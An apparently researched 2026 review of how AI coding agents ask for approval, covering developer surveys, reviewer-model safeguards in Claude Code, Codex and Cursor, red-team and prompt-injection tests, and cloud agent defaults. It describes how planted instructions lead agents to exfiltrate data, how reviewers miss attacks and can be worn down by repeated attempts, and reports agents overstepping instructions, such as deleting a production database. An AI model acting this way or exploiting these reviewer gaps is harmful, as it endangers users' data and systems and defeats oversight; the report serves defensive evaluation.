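Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked developers about their decisions. They interviewed 18 people who use AI agents and used the answers to write a survey, which 115 people completed. The researchers screened out people who had never noticed an agent asking for permission, and 107 people answered the detailed questions about permissions.

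Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so at least a fifth of respondents said this without also saying they read requests carefully.

Developers mostly described quick judgements based on a few signs. About three-quarters look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all (98.1%) are more willing to grant read-only access, and over 80% are more willing to approve requests when the agent works in an isolated environment. About two-thirds (67.3%) are less likely to approve a request that doesn't fit the task. Regardless of context, 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never grant administrator rights.

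These preferences can conflict, because reading a file of passwords is read-only but also involves sensitive data. Claude Code's Manual mode lets the agent read files in the project without asking, unless the user has written a rule against it. A developer who would always refuse to share a password file may therefore never be asked.

Time pressure also weakens review. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver some work and read none of the code, only testing it afterwards. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of a faster tool.

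The survey is better evidence of how developers think about prompts than of how many read them. Salerno and colleagues recruited respondents through their own contacts and social media, and more than half of the respondents work in Sweden or Brazil. Respondents may also have overstated how careful they are, and the researchers had no logs of real decisions to compare with the answers.

### Does experience make people more careful?

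In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Nearly a third of respondents watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. That can be reasonable when the concern is ordinary mistakes, but an agent's good record is weak evidence of what it will do after reading a malicious web page.

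Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers for *From Preventive to Reactive* and watched them complete security-related tasks with Gemini CLI. They grouped the engineers by whether they had learned their trade before AI tools, adopted the tools in mid-career, or used them from the start. An engineer's group didn't reliably predict how well they handled security. None of the engineers put security requirements in their first instruction to the agent, even though some had just explained the relevant risks in the interview.

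Some of the engineers had started restricting their agents' permissions without guidance from an employer or vendor. The study is small and concerns code security more than approval prompts, but it suggests that people can know about a risk and still not act on it in the middle of a task. The same would apply to someone reading an approval prompt.

### Do rules written in advance work better?

If people approve actions too readily while working, they might make better decisions beforehand, when no task is waiting. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant attempted 18 actions involving email, travel, money and personal data. The day's tasks required 11 of these. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25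 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

Yan compared three designs. The first group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group began by writing four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

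The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% for the group that reviewed every action and 53.9% for the group with the model. After statistical adjustment, the rule writers were 20.1 percentage points behind the group that reviewed every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They were 14.5 points behind the group with the model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

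Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision until the moment of action. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about, whereas the group that reviewed every action approved only 40.3%. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead under the rules, a person had explicitly approved 133. No task required private information, so participants could have chosen "never" for it without losing anything. They had no way of knowing that, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

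Yan can't say why the rule writers approved more. They saw requests only in categories they had set to "ask", so that comparison left out people who had firmly ruled something out. This can't explain the whole result, because the rule writers still blocked less overreach when Yan counted the automatic refusals. The result also held when Yan excluded participants added to the rule-writing group after random assignment ended.

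A more basic limitation of the experiment is that Yan decided what counted as overreach. Someone who approved $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it, and no real money was at stake. This objection applies less to the finding that participants felt about equally in control under all three designs. How safe people feel is therefore a poor guide to how much a design blocks.

Yan's participants, who had a few rules to write in a short session, mostly avoided committing to a decision. Many Claude Code users, who may see dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, have made nearly the opposite mistake and committed to rules that cover far more than they probably intended. Few people in either group ended up with a narrow rule that settled a specific question.

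### The case for prompts and the case against

Approval prompts are useful even when there is no attack, because an agent can stay within its permissions and still do something the user didn't want. A developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. A sandbox around the workspace would have allowed those edits, but a prompt would have given the developer a chance to reject them.

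People also learn what an agent does from its approval prompts. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* recommends the default approvals for users who are still learning this or are working on something sensitive. A third argument for prompts is accountability. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) says that security teams need to govern when agents require human approval and to have records that explain agents' behaviour. A stored approval can show who allowed an action, but not whether that person understood it.

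Approval prompts may leave users less safe than a design that asks less often. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frustrated users switch to full-access mode, write overly broad rules, or approve commands they don't understand. The first two do more lasting damage, because a careless approval normally lets through one action, while full access or a broad rule also lets through later ones. The Claude Code figures show that both are common, but not how many people chose them out of frustration. Some may work in containers, where full access is less risky.

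OpenAI and Anthropic both offer reviewer models as the remedy for the failings of manual approval, so they have an interest in stressing those failings. Outside researchers describe a similar problem. Salerno and colleagues cite a review by Wang and colleagues of 59 papers and 21 production systems, which found that current designs leave users with either approval fatigue or agents they don't control.

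The evidence against asking for approval of every action is much stronger than the evidence against asking only occasionally, for actions with serious consequences. Developers say they review those requests more carefully, and occasional prompts are less likely to become routine.

### Proposed changes to prompts

Salerno and colleagues want prompts to show users whether an action can be undone and how, with stronger warnings when it can't. They also want users to be able to refuse a whole approach. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new method respected the refusals. Someone who refuses to let an agent open a password file may be ruling out only that file, or anything that needs the password.

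Researchers disagree about what software should learn from past approvals. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, a system that uses developers' decisions and feedback to adjust when an agent asks for input. Yan suggests that after repeated approvals, the software could ask the user to confirm a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient. Salerno and colleagues object to treating repeated approvals as a preference, because the user may only have been tired or facing a deadline. Yan's confirmation step partly meets this objection, but a tired user could also confirm the rule without considering it.

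Agents could also ask for approval at different points in a task. Salerno and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the final result, since an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Yan proposes showing people who write rules a preview of the actions that "ask" would send back to them, so they can see how much they would still have to decide.

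Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel an action before it goes ahead automatically. The action would no longer need approval, so a user who wasn't paying attention would let it through. Yan therefore limits the idea to actions that the user can reverse, so the software must first be able to tell which actions are reversible.

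## When does a second model approve actions instead of the user, and how well does it do?

Claude Code and Cursor now leave most approval decisions to a reviewer model by default, while Codex does so only if the user turns this on. In the one direct comparison with people, which Anthropic ran on its own product, Claude Code's reviewer blocked 89% of dangerous commands and people refused 13.6%. In an independent test that used other companies' models, auto mode prevented little of the damage when the harmful code was in a script or program that the command started.

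### When reviewers became the default

Cursor changed first, introducing Auto-review in version 3.6 on 29 May 2026. A week earlier, it had deprecated "Ask Every Time", the mode in which the user approved each action. New users can still get the same behaviour by choosing Allowlist mode and leaving the list empty.

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. It planned to extend the change to Enterprise, API and cloud-provider customers within about a month, but its documentation showed that their sessions still started in Manual mode on 23 September. By late November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan and provider, except at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Their sessions start in Manual mode.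 People who had already chosen another default keep it, though Claude Code may ask once whether they want to switch.

Scripts can also start Claude Code with nobody present to answer a prompt. Some of these runs started in auto mode until Anthropic released a change on 16 October. They now start in Manual mode unless the script sets another mode, and Claude Code denies any action that would need approval.

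OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in late April but didn't make it the default at the time, although Trębacz and colleagues present it as a safer default. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, in May 2026 Codex sent requests to the reviewer only if configured to. In September, OpenAI's recommended mode for most tasks was still one in which Codex asks the user.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

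Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order, starting with the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule prompts the user, and a narrow allow rule lets the action run. Claude Code then allows read-only actions and edits in the working folder, except changes to protected paths. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer.

Some risky actions never reach the reviewer. An allow rule for one command can also cover a destructive variation of it. Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the reviewer regardless of the allow rules, but it is off by default. File reads also skip the reviewer. Claude Code asks the user the first time the agent uses its file tools outside the working folder, and doesn't ask again if the user chooses to keep allowing such reads. In the earlier example of the failing test, that answer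 could determine whether the agent may open the credentials file.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls except simple lookups, and CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It also removes tool output, because an attacker's text usually enters there. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to some address for "validation". If the agent follows it, the reviewer receives the upload command but not the file, and nothing in the user's messages explains the upload.

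However, the reviewer can't check facts that appear only in the output. If the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. The reviewer caught less overreach when Anthropic also gave it the explanations and output. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

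The review has two stages. A quick first pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model reasons through the same material before deciding. In March the reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6. By November the default was Sonnet 5, and Anthropic's servers ran the check for many sessions. A separate scanner looks for prompt injection in tool output and adds a warning before the agent reads the output.

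The reviewer works from written rules. By default it blocks downloading and running code, sending sensitive data to outside addresses, deploying to production, force-pushing, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It allows the agent to install packages the project already lists. The rules change often. For example, early versions blocked any direct push to a repository's main branch, but later ones allow it.

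Users can override most of these rules, but only with a specific request. "Force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. No request overrides the rule against sending data out, so users who want to send data out must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The reviewer also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". Those limits can be lost when Claude Code summarises a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

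When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach. At Anthropic, the reviewer stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. If there is no user to ask, the agent skips the action and continues. If the reviewer returns no usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action, which is safer than how its sandbox handles a missing component.

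### How Codex and Cursor use a reviewer

In Codex, the reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise have stopped for the user's approval, such as running a command or editing a file outside the sandbox, reaching a blocked address, or opening a new website. Actions the sandbox permits still run without review. When Codex operates desktop applications, the user still has to approve each application.

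OpenAI and Anthropic made nearly opposite choices about what the reviewer receives. Codex's reviewer gets the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and relevant tool output, and it can look things up in read-only mode. It can therefore check the job number that Claude Code's reviewer has to accept without checking, but text planted by an attacker can also reach it.

After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to use a workaround to get the same result. It ends the turn after three denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks the retry and can deny it again. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. This implies that an action stays blocked if the reviewer gives no verdict.

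Cursor applies three checks in order, according to its *Auto-review Run Mode*. An action that matches an allow rule runs immediately. A shell command that can work in the sandbox runs there. Everything else goes to the reviewer, along with the user's current request and any custom instructions. The reviewer can allow the action, tell the agent to try something else, or prompt the user. If the agent still tries to proceed after a block, the user decides.

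Users can give Cursor's reviewer instructions in plain language, such as requiring approval for every command that involves Amazon's cloud. Cursor also reads these instructions from a file in the project folder, including ones that make the reviewer more willing to allow an action. Claude Code ignores reviewer settings stored in a project, because a downloaded project could otherwise supply its own permissions. The project can still influence Claude Code's reviewer through its CLAUDE.md file.

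| | Claude Code auto mode, November 2026 | Codex Auto-review, May 2026 | Cursor Auto-review, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes, for interactive sessions | No | Yes, as the recommended mode |
| Sandbox also on by default | No | Yes | Yes, where the platform supports it |
| What goes to the reviewer | Most commands and network requests | Requests to cross the sandbox's limits | Actions that match no allow rule and can't run in the sandbox |
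| Tool output given to the reviewer | No | Yes, where relevant | Not documented |
| After repeated blocks | Asks the user | Ends the turn | No fixed limit documented |

### The vendors' first error rates

A reviewer can miss a harmful action or block a harmless one, and Anthropic measured both errors in March 2026. Of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4%, or about 40. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It also missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Because that sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

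The quick first pass alone would have missed 6.6% of the overreach and blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. Anthropic added a second pass, which cut false alarms about twentyfold but more than doubled the amount of overreach missed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it sometimes treated "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) as permission to force-push. Anthropic found no change to the reviewer's instructions that fixed this without unacceptable trade-offs. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, which could have settled what the user meant.

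Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial cases of overreach and 0.7% of artificial prompt injections that ran an outsider's code, stole secrets or uploaded data. The miss rate for prompt injections rose to 9.8% when they also counted destructive deletions and tampering, mostly because the reviewer judged the extra cases not serious enough to block. The two companies wrote their own tests, so we can't tell from these figures whose reviewer is better.

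Trębacz and colleagues show how much a reviewer reduces interruptions. In their snapshot, 720 actions would have stopped for a person without the reviewer, and only three did with it. The reviewer denied seven actions, and after four of those denials the agent found a safer way to continue.

In its March post, Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had been using full-access mode, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action. Five months later, Anthropic made auto mode the default for both groups, based on new evidence that few people review actions that carefully.

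### Testers against the reviewer

The main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, which Anthropic commissioned from a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester did.

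The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, and auto mode blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that auto mode alone blocked 800 and the testers alone refused six, so both stopped 137 and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. In this experiment, adding a person to every decision would therefore have stopped only 0.6 percentage points more, and the person would have had to answer a prompt each time.

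People also did worse on the commands that the reviewer missed, catching six of 116. They refused 13.6% of all the commands, so they would have caught about 16 of those misses if their errors were unrelated to the reviewer's. Some commands probably looked harmless to both, which makes a distracted person a poor backup for a reviewer.

The order of the two checks also matters. If people made the final decision on everything the reviewer blocked, and answered as they did in the study, they would have upheld only 137 of the 937 blocks. Claude Code gives the user this final decision after repeated blocks. A user who knows that the reviewer has just blocked the agent three times would presumably take more care than the testers did, but the experiment didn't test that.

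The testers had no code of their own to lose. People may be more careful on their own machines, so the 13.6% catch rate could be too low for ordinary use, but even tripling it to about 41% would not change the result. The rate does depend heavily on the setting. The people in Yan's experiment who reviewed every action did far better, but seven of the 18 actions they saw were overreach. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to ordinary programming work. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer model's rate stayed the same.

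The experiment also didn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's 0.4% false-alarm rate from March is reassuring, but it came from the company's own staff and an earlier version. Gusto, a payroll company and customer, found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the reviewer is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of those blocks were correct.

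### Flagged sessions and planted attacks

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that let the company use their data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

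These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often each kind was flagged. Suppose its systems flagged one in 100 manual sessions and three in 100 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which would reverse the comparison. Those flagging rates are invented, but no published data rules them out. Auto mode was still optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have been doing different work.

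The safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks testing the reviewer by inserting artificial harmful actions into records of real coding sessions, and gave Anthropic the ones the reviewer missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work. Apollo then tested the updated reviewer on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the original reviewer had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

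Across both sets, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That total includes the attacks Anthropic had used to make its improvements, so it may slightly overstate how well the reviewer performs. The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence of real improvement. Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points, and Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

### What the prompt-injection test measured

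Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to compare how well Claude Code and Codex resist prompt injection, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. The firm prepared 72 scenarios containing hostile text meant to make the agent leak data, commit fraud or help steal passwords. It ran each scenario 10 times, for 720 attempts. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 42 (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

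Auto mode's zero attack success rate with the Claude models is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because attacks on these models rarely succeeded even without one. In full-access mode, which has no reviewer, they succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or twice in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720.

The Codex results are the better sign that extra safeguards can help. In its full-access mode, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded, and switching to Auto-review cut that rate by more than two-thirds. Some of the reduction may come from the sandbox, which full-access mode also removes.

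Several features of the test limit the comparison between the two companies. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, so the test excluded the protections in each company's browser extension. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review in the week before Anthropic published, so the 5.83% applies to the older version. Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against an older Claude model and then kept them fixed. A real attacker could keep adjusting the text to the model being attacked, which succeeds more often.

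### Harm that the command doesn't show

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old build files, and the agent runs `make clean`. A file in the project determines what that command deletes, which could be temporary files or the source code. A reviewer that receives only the command can't tell which.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode in *Shall We Approve?*. They created 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% for the same agent with no approval system. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the harmless twins, so it did not distinguish between the two.

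The researchers also used SABER, an existing set of 682 tasks in which an ordinary request leads to harm if the agent carries it out carelessly. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode, between 15.0% and 18.8% with four other systems that judge the text of requests or commands, and 19.7% with no approval system. The margins of error for auto mode and no approval system overlap, and the agent without approval ran in different software, so it is uncertain whether auto mode reduced harm.

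This test used models from other companies, with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer inside Anthropic's software. Claude models might do better in both roles, so the percentages aren't estimates for the product as sold. The hidden-tool tasks also test something Anthropic chose not to defend against, since auto mode trusts the project in which the session starts. If the agent writes a harmful script and then runs it, Anthropic's reviewer is supposed to examine the script, but it has no record of how a program already in the project was written.

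A stricter reviewer wouldn't solve this. When Wu and colleagues ran their own reviewer on the conversation alone, it reduced harm to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Their system, Caper, instead runs the command before the reviewer decides. It takes a snapshot of an isolated container, runs the command there without network access, and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the snapshot. When Caper replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer, with the same two models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-tool tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER.

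Caper can't undo anything that leaves the container, so it depends on blocking the network or simulating it. A harmful program could also run harmlessly during the trial and do its damage later, and neither set of tasks included such a program. Wu and colleagues are also evaluating their own system, though they have released their code and test tasks.

The study didn't test Codex, because most of the harm in its tasks happens inside the project folder, where Codex's sandbox allows changes without consulting its reviewer. Codex therefore relies on version control and backups to recover from this kind of damage.

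### Reviewers or fixed limits?

*Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), written when auto mode launched, argues that people shouldn't rely on AI to stop prompt injection, because a model can give different answers to similar inputs. Willison wants coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections in a predictable way. His example is the rule that lets an agent install any package a project lists. If the list doesn't fix exact versions, the agent may install a release that an attacker has just tampered with, as had happened that morning with the LiteLLM library. A sandbox wouldn't detect the bad package either, but it could restrict what the package's code read and where it sent the data.

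Vendors largely accept that these reviewers aren't fully predictable. Cursor calls its reviewer "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and advises people who want strict control to approve actions themselves. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers sometimes misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems ever to offer firm guarantees. They also say the reviewer doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox.

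They reply that fixed limits can't account for what the user wants. A network rule treats a force-push the user requested the same as one the agent decided on itself. Anthropic adds that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep, because each new capability needs its own configuration, and that anything needing access to the network or the main machine breaks the isolation. Some users find a sandbox more trouble than it is worth. One replied to Cursor's announcement by asking for the reviewer without the sandbox, saying the sandbox never worked properly and only confused the model.

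Fixed limits have the clearest advantage against repeated attempts. A closed network connection, for example, is as hard to open on the twentieth attempt as on the first. If a reviewer misses 7% of attacks, as in Apollo's retest, and each attempt has the same independent chance, an attacker would get at least one past it about 20% of the time with three attempts and about 77% of the time with 20. These figures are likely too high, because real attempts aren't independent, and a reviewer that blocks one upload will probably block a similar one. They still show why Claude Code and Codex stop after a few blocks.

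Codex and Cursor already combine a reviewer model with a sandbox, so Willison's objection applies most strongly to Claude Code. If Codex's reviewer wrongly approves an action, that action gets past the sandbox, but the sandbox still confines everything else. In Claude Code's default setup, a wrongly approved command runs with access to everything the developer's account can reach. Users can turn on Claude Code's sandbox alongside auto mode. The agent then has to name the network addresses a command needs, and the reviewer's approval opens only those addresses, and only for that command.

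## What may coding agents that run in the vendor's cloud do by default?

A cloud coding agent works on a copy of the project on a machine that the vendor manages. It usually returns its work as a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into the project's main code. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent and OpenAI's Codex cloud both restrict the network by default and leave accepting the result to a person. Cursor's cloud agents and Google's Jules have open internet access. Claude Code on the web limits the network, but it can push to any branch that the repository's rules don't block. Most of the documentation for these products is undated, so some of the defaults below may have changed.

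### What is still at risk on a vendor's machine

The developer's private keys, other projects and logged-in accounts aren't on the cloud machine, so a bad command there can't reach them. If the agent wipes the disk, the developer loses some unfinished work and starts the task again. Vendors therefore leave out many of the approval prompts that local agents use. For example, Cursor's cloud agents run every terminal command without asking.

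A coding agent that runs in the vendor's cloud can still read the user's repository and usually propose or make changes to it. It may also hold secrets, such as the key to a private package library, because builds and tests often need them. If the agent has a network connection, an attacker who manipulates it can steal both the code and the secrets. An agent that holds the login to a live system can also damage that system directly, as Replit's agent did in July 2025 when it deleted a user's production database.

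Files from the developer's machine sometimes reach the cloud as well. If a user starts a Claude Code cloud session from a repository that isn't connected to GitHub, the software uploads the project's full history and any uncommitted changes to tracked files. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*, the upload normally leaves out uncommitted changes to files with names like `.env`. It still includes any password in the project's history.

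### Copilot's branch and pull request rules

Copilot's cloud agent starts when someone assigns it an issue or mentions it on a pull request. According to GitHub, only people with write access to the repository can start it, and it never receives comments from anyone else. GitHub also removes hidden text, such as HTML comments, before passing an issue to the agent. A maintainer could presumably still assign it an issue in which a stranger has written hostile instructions in visible text.

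For a new task, GitHub creates a branch whose name begins with `copilot/`, and the agent can push only to that branch. When someone mentions the agent on an existing pull request, it can push to that request's branch instead. The agent can make only simple pushes and can't run Git commands itself, which should rule out the force-push in the earlier failing-test example.

The agent opens its pull requests as drafts. It can't mark them as ready, approve them or merge them, so a person has to review and merge them. The person who requested the work can't approve the pull request either, a restriction GitHub added to support repositories that require an approval before merging. If a repository doesn't require approval, the requester can presumably merge the changes alone.

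Many projects use GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automatic jobs, to run tests or deploy software when a pull request changes. By default, these jobs don't run on Copilot's work until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". Without this step, they could run the agent's code before anyone had looked at it, and some of them have secrets that the agent never had. The approval requirement can be turned off for a repository to get test results sooner.

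Copilot also checks its own code by default before it finishes. It looks for security flaws and exposed keys, compares new dependencies with a database of malware and serious vulnerabilities, and runs Copilot's code reviewer on the changes. None of these checks requires a paid security licence, which fits the government agencies' view that safe settings shouldn't cost extra.

### What Copilot's firewall covers

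A firewall limits the agent's internet access by default. It always allows the addresses Copilot needs to work with GitHub. A recommended allowlist, also on by default, adds package repositories for Linux and common programming languages, container registries such as Docker Hub, and a few other services. If the firewall blocks a request, GitHub posts a warning on the pull request that shows reviewers the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

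GitHub documents large gaps in the firewall, which covers only programs that the agent starts through its shell tool inside the GitHub Actions environment. It doesn't cover connectors or the setup steps that a repository can define to install software before the agent starts. GitHub also warns that a sophisticated attack may get past it. Repository administrators can add addresses or turn the firewall off, unless their organisation has fixed the setting.

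The gap during setup is more serious if the user has given Copilot any secrets. These are stored separately from the secrets workflows use, and GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables* says they can supply values to both the setup steps and the tools Copilot runs later. A tampered package installed during setup could read a key and send it anywhere. If the agent installed the same package later through its shell, the package could still read the key, but the firewall would restrict where it could send it.

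### Codex's two phases

Codex cloud separates installing software from working on the code. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex creates a container, copies in the chosen branch and runs a setup script with internet access to install what the project needs. It then cuts off the network, unless the user has chosen otherwise, and the agent starts editing code and running tests. When the agent finishes, the user sees its answer and a list of every changed line, and decides whether to open a pull request.

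Setup scripts can use the environment's secrets, but Codex removes those secrets before the agent starts. If the agent then follows an instruction planted by an attacker, it can't steal them, and it has no connection for sending the code out.

This protection depends on where the user stores a key. Codex's ordinary environment variables stay available for the whole task, so the agent can still read an access key saved as one. A setup script that copies a secret into a configuration file might also leave it on the disk for the agent to find.

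Codex's setup phase is safe only if everything that runs during it is trustworthy, because any code in a package's installer can use both the secrets and the internet. Codex can reuse a prepared container for up to 12 hours. On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone who uses the environment shares that container, so one bad package could affect several people's tasks.

### Turning on internet access in Codex

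OpenAI added internet access for the agent phase in June 2025 and left it off by default. Users can turn it on separately for each environment. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists three starting points: an empty allowlist, a preset list called "Common dependencies", and unrestricted access. Users can also limit the agent to the types of request that normally fetch data, which blocks ordinary uploads.

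When internet access is on, the agent can read text written by strangers and send data out. In OpenAI's example, a user asks Codex to fix an issue that contains hidden instructions. Codex follows them and sends details of the latest commit to an attacker's server. Even in this case, Codex would have removed the stored secrets, but the agent would still have the source code.

The preset list has 71 domains, including GitHub, GitLab and Google's main domain. In *Codex agent internet access*, Willison approved of the default but warned that any site on the list might offer a way to leak data, so he also thought it wise to limit the types of request.

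### How the other cloud agents compare

| Product | Network by default | Secrets | Pushing and merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Allowlist, for shell commands only | Available to the agent's tools | One branch; a person merges |
| Codex cloud | Off after setup | Setup only; ordinary variables remain | User decides whether to open a pull request |
| Claude Code on the web | Allowlist of about 130 entries | Some keys stay outside the machine; ordinary variables don't | Any branch the repository's rules allow |
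| Jules | Open | Variables, if the user enables them for a task | User publishes a branch or opens a pull request |
| Cursor cloud agents | Open | Hidden from the model but present on the machine, if marked as runtime secrets | Write access to the repository; no merge rule in its security settings |
| Devin | Default unclear; administrators can set limits | Repository secrets available | Same branch rules as a human engineer |

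**Claude Code on the web** gives each session a new virtual machine. Anthropic's *Cloud environments* lists the addresses that a new environment can reach by default. They include every address under Amazon's main cloud domain, and so Amazon's storage in all regions, which anyone can rent. Cursor warns its customers not to allow every address in even one region of that storage, because an agent under an attacker's control could send data to any account there.

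Anthropic is stricter about credentials. The user's GitHub login stays outside the machine, and a proxy adds it to outgoing requests. Users can store other keys as "network secrets", which work the same way. The agent can use such a key but can't read it, so an attacker might misuse the service during the session but couldn't keep the key. However, any command Claude runs can normally read ordinary environment variables.

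The same proxy blocks branch deletion but doesn't limit which branches Claude can update. According to Anthropic, auto mode doesn't block pushes to the main branch either. A team that wants every change to go through a pull request therefore needs branch protection, a set of GitHub rules on who can change a branch and how.

Anthropic's scheduled cloud runs, called routines, have different defaults. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* says routines are limited to branches whose names begin with `claude/`, but that page appears to be older than the proxy's documentation and the limit may have changed. Routines don't ask for approval while they run, and they can make changes through all of the user's connectors except those the user removes. A routine meant only to label bug reports could therefore also post in the company's Slack.

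Claude can watch a pull request and push fixes when a test fails or a reviewer comments, but only if the user turns this on. Its replies appear under the user's name. Anthropic warns that a reply can set off automated jobs in some repositories, including jobs that deploy infrastructure.

**Jules** runs each task in a new virtual machine with internet access. Google's *FAQ*, written during the public beta, makes users responsible for the code they run and tells them to keep keys out of the repository. Since October 2025, users have been able to give a task access to a repository's environment variables, and Google's *Use Environment Variables In Jules* (2025) says that Jules then has them until the task ends. A researcher had told Google in May 2025 that a prompt injection could make Jules send anything it could access to an outside server. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules* made the finding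 public after the beta, when the researcher believed Google had only partly fixed the problem. Google is now winding Jules down in favour of Antigravity, and users have until 11 November 2027 to finish their projects, according to TechRadar's *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent*.

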